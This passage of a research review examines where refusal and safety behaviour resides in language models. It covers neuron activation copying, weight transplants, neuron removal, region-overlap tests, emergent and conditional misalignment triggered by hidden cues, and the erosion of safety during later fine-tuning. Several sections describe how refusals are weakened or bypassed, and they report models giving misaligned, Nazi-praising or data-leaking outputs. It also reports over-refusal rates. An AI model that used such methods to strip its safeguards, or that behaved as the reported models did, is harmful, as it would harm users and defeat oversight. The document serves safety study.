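Chen and colleagues tested whether the top-scoring neurons affect safety by copying those neurons' activations from the aligned model into the unaligned one as it wrote. For each token, both models read the text so far, and the unaligned model chose the next token using the copied activations. Copying the activations of 20,000 neurons, or 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, restored over 90% of the aligned models' safety performance. Copying those of randomly chosen neurons, with the same number from each layer, had no effect. Training runs with five different random seeds led to sets of top-scoring neurons that overlapped by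 more than 95%.

The 90% figure overstates the effect of copying activations. Chen and colleagues measured safety with a cost model, which gives safer answers a lower score. On their main test, Gemma scored −8.2 before DPO, −13.6 after it, and −12.6 with the copied activations. The last score is 93% of the aligned model's, but copying closed only 81% of the gap between the scores before and after DPO (4.4 of 5.4 points). Across all three models and four tests, it closed between 67% and 104% of the gap. Copying activations for about 5% of the neurons therefore still had a large effect.

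These neurons don't seem to be specific to safety. When Chen and colleagues examined which output tokens the top neurons in Llama-2 promote, they found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. Many of the same neurons also changed when the researchers trained the models for helpfulness. Copying activations from a helpfulness-trained model into about 15,000 shared neurons made the safety-trained models more helpful and less safe.

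The design also restricted where safety could appear, because Chen and colleagues trained only adapters that rescale feed-forward activations. All the original weights stayed fixed, so DPO could not have changed the attention weights. Copying a neuron's activation also carries over the effects of changes in earlier layers, as in the patching experiments described above.

### Transplanting weights between models

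Moving weights instead of activations avoids this last problem. In August 2026, Zong and colleagues replaced some of the weights in a model without safety training with the corresponding weights from a related, safety-trained model, then counted how often the resulting model refused.

The experiments used two pairs of models, each consisting of an original model and a safety-trained version of it. RealSafe-R1-7B is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with further training on about 15,000 safety examples, and saferlhf_ultra_sft is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on a safety dataset. Neither safety-trained version went through standard RLHF, so the results may not carry over to models that did.

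For each pair of models, Zong and colleagues selected 30 requests from each of three sets of harmful requests, keeping only those that the safety-trained model had refused and its counterpart had answered. The safety-trained model would therefore score about 30 and its counterpart about 0, and the hybrid's score indicates how much refusal transferred with the weights. The table gives refusals out of 30.

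| Weights transplanted | RealSafe: TwinPrompt | RealSafe: SGXSTest | RealSafe: AdvBench | Llama: TwinPrompt | Llama: SGXSTest | Llama: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In every comparison, the MLP weights recovered at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. In a larger test with the RealSafe pair, the MLP weights recovered 61 of 100 refusals and the attention weights recovered 8. The MLP weights also produced more over-refusal. The hybrid with RealSafe's MLP weights refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, which Zong and colleagues had selected in a similar way, and the hybrid with RealSafe's attention weights refused 2.

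The comparison favours the MLP weights because there are more of them. Based on the models' published dimensions, the MLP matrices contain about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices in Qwen, and about four times as many in Llama. Even 61 refusals against 8 is roughly in proportion to the number of weights moved. Zong and colleagues didn't compare equal numbers of each kind, so their results are evidence that the MLP weights matter more as a whole, but not that a typical MLP weight matters more than a typical attention weight.

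To see which depth mattered most, researchers divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and ran a greedy search. The search transplants the block that produces the most refusals, then adds whichever remaining block increases refusals most, and continues until it has moved every block. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of requests.

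That consistency is less impressive than it sounds, because layers 8 to 11 never led by more than one refusal on SGXSTest. They tied with four other blocks in the RealSafe pair, and no single block produced any refusals in the Llama pair. Zong and colleagues broke these ties by counting safe answers that weren't refusals. On the 100 requests, layers 8 to 11 led again, with 13 refusals against 11 for the next block.

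The results for half the network are also evidence against a single location for refusal in RealSafe. The second half of its layers, which doesn't include layers 8 to 11, recovered 44 of the 100 refusals, while the first half recovered 24. In the Llama pair, nearly all the transferable refusal came from the first half. The middle layers may well contribute more than most, but this evidence doesn't show that most of the refusal behaviour is located there.

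Adding blocks sometimes made the hybrid refuse less. With the RealSafe pair on TwinPrompt, refusals rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with all seven. Refusals fell at some point in five of the six searches, and Zong and colleagues concluded that the blocks interact. This is plausible, since safety training adjusted all the weights together and the hybrid was never trained as a whole, so a transplanted block may receive inputs unlike those it had in its original model.

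Some of the declines are probably noise. Once all seven blocks are in place, the hybrid is the same model whatever order the search followed. Yet its published counts of wrongly refused requests, out of the same 30 from OR-Bench, are 3, 3 and 6 for the three orders. The difference probably comes from randomness in how the models' answers were sampled. Chance alone may therefore shift a count by three, and only two of the declines are larger than that, from 24 to 19 and from 8 to 4. The search also tends to exaggerate the peaks, because it keeps whichever combination happened to do best on those requests.

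Zong and colleagues chose requests on which the two original models disagreed, so the counts don't measure refusal rates for harmful requests in general. They also moved weights in only one direction, which tests whether the weights are sufficient for refusal but not whether they are necessary.

### Neurons that affect the wording of a refusal

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched a single finished model for the neurons behind particular behaviours. They began with the refusal gap, which is the average score the model gives to first tokens typical of refusals minus the average for first tokens typical of compliance. They ran each harmful request twice, once as written and once with a small change that made the harm harder for the model to recognise.

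Each neuron then gets the score

I = c · Δa

where c is the amount by which one unit of the neuron's activation raises the refusal gap, and Δa is the change in its activation between the two runs. If c is 0.5 and the activation falls from 6 to 2, the score is −2, so the neuron accounts for a fall of 2 in the gap. A neuron that reacts strongly to the change but has no effect on the first token scores zero. Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their scores and removed the top ones to see whether the gap really shrank.

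In Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, researchers selected 50 of 350,208 neurons, or 0.014%. All 50 were in the last fifth of the network. Removing them reduced the refusal gap by 64% on the 16 requests used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. The cut-off of 50 does not mark a natural boundary, although the effect levelled off at about 37 neurons.

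With these neurons removed, the model complied with only three of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, and all three responses contained disclaimers. The form of the response changed in 80% of cases, most often from a stock refusal to a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control how the model words a refusal, not whether it refuses.

Another of their tests seems to contradict this. With the same number of neurons removed, they counted 12 of 14 requests as switching from refusal to compliance. In that test they checked only the first 60 tokens, so they may have counted answers that opened without a stock refusal but would have gone on to give a warning. The paper doesn't resolve the conflict, and the claim about wording depends on the classification of the 520 longer results.

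Liu and colleagues applied the method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. Removing the selected neurons reduced the relevant gap by 64% for refusal and by 80% for sycophancy, which they tested with false claims that the user expected the model to accept. Removing them had no effect on the other six behaviours: choosing between English and Chinese, recalling facts, reasoning step by step, detecting maths, using tools and writing code. For these six, the method found neurons that reacted to changes in the prompts, but the behaviours didn't depend on them.

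Liu and colleagues propose that training concentrates a behaviour in a few feed-forward neurons when the behaviour opposes a tendency from pretraining. Safety training, for example, has to counteract a pretrained model's tendency to go along with a request or a false claim. By contrast, the model can already answer in Chinese or write code. The idea is attractive, but it rests on two positive cases, and it isn't always clear which behaviours oppose pretraining. In their summary of the eight behaviours, they classify tool use as not opposing pretraining, but elsewhere they write that tool use in Qwen models does oppose it and depends on attention.

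The result also varies by model. Removing 50 neurons reduced the refusal gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. The method covers only feed-forward neurons and the first token of the answer, so the lack of effect in Gemma-2-9B doesn't rule out that refusal is localized in that model.

The neurons responsible for a behaviour may not be the ones whose weights changed in training. When Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training, all the weight changes above their threshold were in attention, and none were in the 50 neurons they had identified. They suggest that training redirects signals through existing neurons. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, likewise found that refusal neurons exist before alignment, and that alignment changes when they fire.

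This is hard to reconcile with the transplants, in which MLP weights accounted for most of the refusal. If post-training had not changed those weights, transplanting them would have had no effect. The two studies used different models and training methods, which may fully explain the conflict. The threshold could also exclude many small changes to MLP weights that matter in combination. A transplant includes every change, however small, so it is better evidence of what the MLP weights contribute, at least in the two pairs tested.

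### Comparing regions from different datasets

All these methods depend on a sample of requests. If a safety region is a real part of the model, the methods should select roughly the same weights when given different samples of harmful requests. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this for four published methods. One uses Boyi Wei and colleagues' weight scores. The others select neurons, whole layers, or weights in LoRA adapters, which are small matrices that developers train instead of the full model.

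They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of items in every set divided by the number in at least one:

IoU = |S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ| / |S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ|

Identical sets have an IoU of 1, and sets with no weights in common have an IoU of 0. If two sets of 100 weights share 60, their union contains 140 (100 + 100 − 60), so the IoU is 60/140, or about 0.43. This is lower than the 60% overlap because the union includes the unshared weights from both sets.

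For each method except the layer-based one, Li and colleagues used the dataset from the original paper and nine samples from a large public collection of harmful requests. They calculated a single IoU across the ten resulting regions, before and after removing weights that also scored highly on harmless instructions. The ranges cover the models tested and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cut-offs between 1% and 9%.

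| Method | Ten-way IoU | After removing general-purpose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, SNIP score | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Single weights, Wanda score | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA weights | 0.39–0.45 (Mistral: 0.01) | 0.08–0.09 (Mistral: 0.001) |
| Whole layers | Not reproduced | Not reproduced |

Li and colleagues reproduced the first stage of the layer-based method but not the second. The first stage compares how a model represents harmful and harmless requests at each layer. With all ten harmful datasets, the two kinds of request began to separate in a similar range of middle layers, as the original paper had reported. The second stage is meant to find the exact boundaries of the safety layers by strengthening or weakening a range of layers and counting over-refusals. The code for counting refusals wasn't available, so they built their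 own judge with GPT-4, which agreed closely with a human rater. They couldn't reproduce the published refusal counts, and different datasets gave different boundaries. In Llama-2, the upper boundary could have been layer 16, 20, 24 or 29.

The subject of the requests affects which weights the methods select. Li and colleagues made datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For the SNIP and Wanda scores, datasets with more similar content led to more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. Correlations for the neuron method were much weaker, between 0.12 and 0.28. Some of the weights with high SNIP or Wanda scores may therefore help the model recognise a topic and have little to do with refusing.

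Changing the source of the data had a similar effect. The nine samples from the public collection were nearly identical in content. Li and colleagues tested the neuron method on Llama-3-8B with general-purpose neurons removed. Adding the last of the nine samples to the comparison lowered the IoU by only 3.3%, while adding the original paper's dataset last instead lowered it by 23.7%.

This helps explain why other neuron studies reported such stable results. Chen and colleagues found an overlap above 95% between training runs that used the same data with different random seeds. *Perturbation Probing* selected 50 neurons using each of two random halves of the same requests, and 47 matched (IoU 0.89). With requests about suicide, only about 33 of the 50 neurons matched those found with general harmful requests (IoU 0.49). Changing the token used to represent refusal reduced the overlap further,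 to 30%.

### Two readings of the overlap

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reliably find a safety region that is independent of the data. They leave open whether no such region exists or one exists that the methods miss.

Ten-way IoU is a strict test, though. A weight counts as shared only if it is selected with all ten datasets, but selection with just one is enough to enlarge the union. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 1% of the weights selected, the IoU was 0.29. The shared weights therefore make up between 31% and 80% of each region. The share is 31% if each unshared weight in the union is missing from just one region, and 80% if each appears in just one. The highest IoU in the table, 0.72, puts the share between 74% and 96%.

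The overlap is also far above chance. If two datasets each selected 1% of the weights at random, 0.01% of the weights would be in both selections and 1.99% in at least one, for an IoU of about 0.005. Ten such selections would share essentially no weights. The methods are therefore finding something stable in the model, even at the lowest SNIP score in the table.

Much of the overlap between regions may have nothing to do with safety. Suppose that two regions of 100 weights share 60, and that 40 of the shared weights matter for all text. Removing those 40 leaves each region with 60 weights, 20 of them shared, and lowers the IoU from 0.43 to 0.20. The real results follow this pattern. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU fell from 0.62 to 0.16 with the neuron method, and from 0.29 to 0.18 with SNIP at one pair of cut-offs. These lower figures are still well above chance for regions this small, so some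 of the overlap does seem specific to safety data, though much less than the raw scores suggest.

The evidence fits a rough area with an uncertain edge better than a sharply defined region or no region at all, and Li and colleagues mention this possibility. They also suggest that other neurons may compensate if a developer freezes a region, which would fit the redundancy that researchers found across layers in activation experiments. Where a function has several backups, two methods can correctly identify different weights that affect refusal.

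For a developer who wants to preserve safety during later training, whether protecting the region works matters more than whether studies agree exactly on its location. Findings on this also conflict. According to Li and colleagues, Boyi Wei's team found that freezing the region it had identified did not stop harmful fine-tuning. Li and Kim, however, preserved most safety behaviour by freezing 7.5% of a model's components, including some that also served general ability.

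Li and colleagues compared only which weights each region contained and left the regions' effects on behaviour for future work. A direct test would disable the region found with one dataset and measure how often the model still refuses requests from all the others. If refusals fell about equally for every kind of harm, the differences between regions would matter little in practice. If they fell mainly for requests like those used to find the region, researchers would be wrong to treat that region as the location of the model's safety training.

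## Training experiments with known data

Most studies described so far tested finished models whose developers don't publish their safety training data. Researchers who train a model themselves know which examples they added, so they can compare what it learned with what those examples covered. They can also train a second model on data that differ in one respect and see whether it behaves differently.

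Suppose a team trains a model to refuse requests about weapons, using only chats. If the model then refuses requests about fraud too, the training has spread to another topic. The team can also test the model on weapons requests when it acts as an agent. If it still carries them out, the training hasn't spread beyond chats. Xue and colleagues used a similar design to show that models learn to refuse in harmless situations that resemble the harmful ones in their safety data.

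### Bad behaviour learned from narrow data

Researchers can also teach a model bad behaviour and then test how well good examples remove it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, did this mainly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some of them had earlier fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which every answer contained insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, such as by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They call this emergent misalignment.

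The standard test for emergent misalignment has eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Each model answers each question 100 times, and GPT-4o judges whether each answer is coherent and whether it is misaligned. The test measures how often a model gives misaligned answers to ordinary questions, rather than how often it refuses requests. The results are still relevant to safety training because the remedies Dubiński and colleagues tested are forms of safety training.

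As a first remedy, the researchers mixed helpful, honest and harmless chat replies in with the insecure code. They then asked the model the eight questions with and without a system prompt to write its answer as a Python string, as in a programming task. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Standard questions | Questions with the coding format |
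|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

On the standard questions, a GPT-4o model trained on data that was 90% insecure code gave almost as few misaligned answers as one trained on no insecure code. With a coding format, some misaligned answers appeared even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. The format alone can't have caused them, because the original GPT-4o gave none with the same format.

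In a second dataset, the researchers chose the cue themselves by including a poisonous ingredient in every fish or seafood recipe and in no other recipe. After training on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when the questions mentioned the sea. For example, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned for a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% for one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. None of these users asked for a recipe, so the model had learned something broader than to poison fish dishes. Misalignment was less closely tied to the cue in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several of the standard questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

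The second remedy was to train on insecure code first and on good chat replies afterwards, as a developer might after discovering the problem. After 10,000 good replies, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions used the coding format, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. This is much weaker evidence than the results for mixed data, because 0.41% is only about ten of the 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers each, three training runs). Some of the bad behaviour evidently remained, but the good replies removed nearly all of it.

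### Framing the bad behaviour as requested

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look requested or expected. This is meant to teach the model to behave badly only when asked. In one related dataset, users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar classroom framing. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect (0.3%).

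Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious. Misaligned answers later returned under other system prompts, including some with instructions to be truthful. The same prompts did not produce misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

One dataset mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When the researchers used that format to ask the trained model its name, it answered as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with an instruction about role-playing suppressed this in nine of ten training runs. But when the researchers included the same instruction in the test, those nine models answered as Hitler nearly every time. Some did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character, an instruction that shares several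 words with the original but has the opposite meaning. The trigger's breadth depended on the wording of the inoculation prompt, since a different prompt produced a much narrower trigger that responded only to close paraphrases.

Two changes that bring the experiment closer to reinforcement learning made misaligned answers less frequent. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that described this behaviour. When they repeated the instruction during testing, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with written-out reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning text may not account for most of the drop, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed that text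 and kept only the final answers.

Dubiński and colleagues stress that the remedies can still be worthwhile, because they often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and reduce it when the cues are present. In the earlier work, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65% of the time in coding contexts, compared with 22% to 25% for the mixtures above, although the test prompts may have differed. In the Hitler experiment, however, the remedy did not reduce misalignment when the cue was present. The role-playing instruction had lowered the rate to zero without inoculation, and it became a trigger only after inoculation was used.

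### What a clean test score can establish

A model can fit mixed training data by learning a rule that depends on context. In the recipe data, it could learn to include poison if the dish contains fish and to cook normally otherwise. A model that has learned this rule perfectly will pass a test without fish, because the test covers only the dishes it cooks normally.

The overall rate of bad answers on a test is

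m = q · m₁ + (1 − q) · m₀

where q is the share of test prompts that contain the cue, m₁ is the rate of bad answers with the cue, and m₀ is the rate without it. Suppose m₁ is 20%, m₀ is zero and one prompt in 1,000 contains the cue. The overall rate is then 0.02%, and a test with 800 independent prompts has about an 85% chance of finding no bad answers at all. If programmers use the same model and half their prompts contain the cue, one answer in ten will be bad. A larger test of the same kind would help only slowly. A test designed around the training data could find the problem with a few dozen prompts, but its designer would have to know or guess which features of the data matter.

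Safety training can produce the same pattern. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used chat-like prompts to give RLHF safety training to models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored. The training removed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models acted as agents. Released models show similar gaps between chat and agent tasks, but in this experiment the researchers knew that the safety training had covered only chat-like prompts. The result is good evidence that models can stay misaligned on agent tasks because their safety training left those tasks out.

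### Three ways to train refusals

Experimenters can also keep the data roughly constant and change the training method. Nguyen and colleagues applied plain SFT, SFT with written-out reasoning and ORPO to three open base models. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak test that each model answered unsafely, and the percentage of XSTest's 250 safe questions that it refused.

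| Model and test | Base | Plain SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe answers | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, unsafe answers | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, unsafe answers | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong refusals | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, wrong refusals | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, wrong refusals | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

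ORPO produced the fewest unsafe answers in all three models, and plain SFT produced the most wrong refusals. SFT with reasoning did little better than plain SFT on these disguised requests, although it had reduced unsafe answers sharply on the smaller set of 420 harmful prompts described at the start.

Some of ORPO's advantage may come from its training data rather than the method. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO used 11,179 prompts, apparently all from BeaverTails, so the ORPO models may have seen almost three times as many safety examples. The two kinds of SFT are easier to compare because they used the same mix of prompts, but GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, so models trained on it may have learned some of GPT-4o's judgment.

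Nguyen and colleagues then compared how the trained models produced refusals. In every model, the refusal directions from plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. Adding reasoning to SFT therefore seems to consistently change how the models produce refusals.

The concentration of refusal varied more. In Llama after plain SFT, an attention head that worked against refusal had the largest effect. After SFT with reasoning, one late feed-forward block promoted refusal far more than any other component, and after ORPO this effect was spread over several such blocks. In Gemma, ORPO spread the effect about as evenly as plain SFT did. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the largest effects with every method.

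Nguyen and colleagues argue that these structures help explain which attacks work. They attribute the weakness of plain SFT in Llama and Gemma to a concentration of refusal in attention heads. But their measurements show no such concentration in Gemma, where the individual effects after plain SFT were in the same range as after ORPO (0.24 to 0.47). Even so, the plain SFT model gave unsafe answers to 31.0% of the 420 harmful prompts, while the ORPO model gave none. At least in this case, how widely refusal is spread across a model's components is a poor indicator of how safe the model is.

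### Three properties that no method combined

Nguyen and colleagues propose that a well-aligned model should have three properties:

- Refusal doesn't depend on a few components.
- Steering the model towards safety doesn't reduce its general ability.
- Developers can correct its safety behaviour with small, local changes.

None of the three training methods produced all three properties, and the researchers call this a trilemma.

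Steering hardly changed Gemma's scores on 200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but it sharply lowered Llama's. After plain SFT, Llama scored 35.5% without steering, 16.5% with a moderate push towards refusal and 0% with a stronger one. Guessing would give about 25%, so the 0% score means that the model had stopped producing usable answers.

Local correction, by steering a single attention head, failed in every case the researchers tried. It did little for Gemma after plain SFT, increased over-refusal after ORPO, and made Llama repeat itself. Steering whole layers worked better, reducing Gemma's unsafe answers by 18.8 points after SFT with reasoning. In the ORPO version, it lowered wrong refusals from 31.2% to 20.4% with only a small loss of safety.

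Nine small models each lacked at least one of the three properties, but this does not show that the properties must conflict. Distributed refusal and local correction do conflict almost by definition, because a model with many backups for refusal will be hard to correct locally. The experiments give no similar reason to expect distributed refusal to reduce general ability, and Gemma seems to have had both after plain SFT.

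Small differences in the measurements are also weak evidence, because two runs of the same Gemma ORPO model with the same settings gave different results for 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

### Later training on harmless tasks

Developers often train a model further after its safety training. The six-step experiment by Qi and colleagues showed how quickly harmful examples can undo refusals during this later training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes sharp rises in harmful compliance after fine-tuning on harmless examples too, sometimes with as few as 100. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on grade-school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did.

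In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training models to act as agents. They fine-tuned aligned models on harmless web browsing or coding examples, then gave them harmful tasks. The table shows the browsing results as percentages of harmful tasks. The last two columns show what remains after subtracting completed and refused tasks.

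| Model | Completed before | Completed after | Refused before | Refused after | Neither before | Neither after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8 | 61.9 | 31.7 | 7.9 | 44.4 | 30.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.0 | 54.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 69.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3 | 57.1 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 30.2 |

Completion of harmful tasks rose by 27 to 43 points, but only Llama refused less often. GLM and Qwen had rarely refused before the training. They had mostly failed at the harmful tasks, and the training made them more competent. All three models also completed more harmless tasks afterwards. Completing more harmful tasks makes a model more dangerous, but it doesn't always mean that its safety training has worn off.

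The coding results are better evidence of lost refusals. In all five models tested, the refusal rate fell and harmful completions rose. The refusal rate fell from 15.2% to 2.6% in Llama and from 19.9% to 3.2% in Gemini 2.0 Flash, but by only three percentage points in GPT-4o mini.

Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals in the browsing test began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave high probabilities to opening words that start a task. When Hahm and colleagues supplied "I can't" as the opening, the model refused every harmful browsing task but also completed less than half as many harmless ones. An automated search then found openings that raised refusals of harmful browsing tasks by an average of 68.3% while barely affecting harmless ones. The fine-tuned models could evidently still distinguish the two kinds of task. Fine-tuning seems to have made them tend to begin their responses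 by starting the task, which fits the earlier evidence that the opening tokens control refusal.

### Reinforcement learning for search

Reinforcement learning on harmless questions can leave ordinary refusals intact and still make a model less safe. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a search engine. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and the output had the right format, but not on whether the output was harmful.

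On plain harmful requests, the models' refusal scores stayed within about one point of those of the instruction-tuned models they started from. They often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, such as looking up the legal consequences of a crime. When the researchers made the models search before they could refuse, the models wrote queries close to the original harmful request and often followed them with more queries. Refusal scores fell by up to 23.8%, and the safety of the search queries fell by up to 69.6%.

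It isn't clear how much reinforcement learning contributed to the largest fall in safety. Yang and colleagues describe the fall in one place as a comparison with the instruction-tuned models, and in another as a comparison with the same trained models when they didn't search first. The second comparison would overstate the effect of the training, because the instruction-tuned models also became less safe when they searched first. The trained models were still consistently less safe than the models they started from under the same conditions, across four model sizes and two algorithms.

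Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward: training favours queries that closely match the question because they usually help find the answer. They also found a direction in the residual stream that controlled how harmful the queries were. Over 200 training steps, the models' activations moved about 2.5 times as far along this direction as the original models' activations. In Qwen, it was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, and steering along the refusal direction changed the words of a refusal but not the content of a search.

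An intervention during training supports the explanation. When the researchers penalized movement along this direction, the models' safety returned to its original level without any harmful examples in the data, and the models answered questions about as accurately as before. Penalizing movement along a random direction did not have this benefit.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report a more favourable result for reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Their models became better at reasoning while safety stayed the same or improved on five adversarial tests. They also derive upper limits on how far safety can drift when a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

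A general inequality makes such limits possible. For a given prompt, the probability of any behaviour can change by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence in nats. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, the chance of a refusal can change by at most 0.1. But a developer who trains on maths problems measures the divergence on those problems, and even if it is small there, it could still be large on harmful requests.

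The two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict. Yang and colleagues also rewarded correct answers and found that refusals survived on plain requests. The weakness appeared in the search queries, which a test of ordinary replies wouldn't measure.

### A case in which safety training lasted

Plaut (2026) found in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* that most of the safety remained after later training, although he had expected it to erode. He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate but risky requests, such as freeing up disk space by deleting files. The safe response is usually to check or ask before acting, so refusal is seldom the right measure of safety. Another model scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.

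The four open models he chose, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, had already had safety training from their developers, but they scored poorly on safety because they tended to act at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore first trained them for safety on half of the tasks, using DPO, and then for helpfulness. He tested them on the other half. The share of the safety gain that lasted is

Persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

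where each S is a safety score, after safety training and then helpfulness training (both), after helpfulness training alone (help), or after safety training alone (safe). If the three scores were 2.34, 1.5 and 2.5, persistence would be 0.84/1.0, or 84%. That is also the average he found, and the figure ranged from 64% to 105% across models and settings. When he reversed the order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived the later safety training.

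Across all the trained models, safety also tended to fall as helpfulness rose (R² = 0.77), even though some runs in the training data had scored highly on both. This trade-off makes it hard to tell whether safety persisted because it was durable or because the second stage of training was weak. Helpfulness training only slightly raised the helpfulness of models that had already had safety training, and the trend suggests that a larger gain would have come with a larger drop in safety. Plaut acknowledges that his helpfulness training may have been ineffective, though he doubts it. By contrast, Hahm and colleagues' browsing examples raised Llama's success on harmless tasks from 2.4% to 22.4%.

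### Why later training has different effects

The studies differ in their training methods and in what they count as safety.

| Study | Later training | Measure of safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahm and colleagues | Supervised examples of completed tasks | Harmful tasks completed or refused | Completions rose, and refusals fell in most comparisons |
| Yang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning for search | Refusals, answers and search queries | Safety fell most when the search came first |
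| Cho and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Five adversarial tests | Safety held or improved |
| Plaut | DPO for helpfulness | Risky actions on mostly legitimate requests | Most of the safety gain lasted |

A promising explanation for the pattern is how closely the safety training matched the later training. Plaut used the same type of task and the same tools for both kinds of training and for testing. Hahm and colleagues started with models that, as far as is publicly known, developers had trained to refuse mainly in chats, and then trained them in a setting where refusals were already rare. Safety behaviour trained in a setting may survive further training there better than behaviour that only carried over from chat. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since most of the models in the first, second and fourth studies had between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

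The content of the examples may also matter. In the web and coding data, the model always went ahead with the task, so training rewarded action at the start of every reply. Plaut used pairs of more and less helpful runs, and a run that gathers information before acting can be both helpful and safe. His data may therefore have done less to train away the cautious behaviour.

Training also penalized his models for moving away from the safety-trained version. He argues that this can't explain the result, because the first stage used the same kind of penalty and still changed the models a great deal. That is a fair reply, but the penalty may have contributed. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give each kind of later training to a separate copy of the same safety-trained agent, then test all the copies on both harmful requests and risky but legitimate ones.

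Removing obviously harmful examples may not be enough to protect a model either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B in a simulated workplace where it could leak confidential information. The rate of leaking rose from 4.6% to about 24% after training on adversarial tool-use data, which was written to include harmful behaviour, and filtering that data made no clear difference. Harmless tool-use data written from scratch raised the rate to 15.5%. Much of the increase may therefore come from training on tool use in general, and some from something in the adversarial data that the filter missed. The result extends the concern about later training to leaking, but the experiment didn't directly measure refusals.

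### Small models and artificial data

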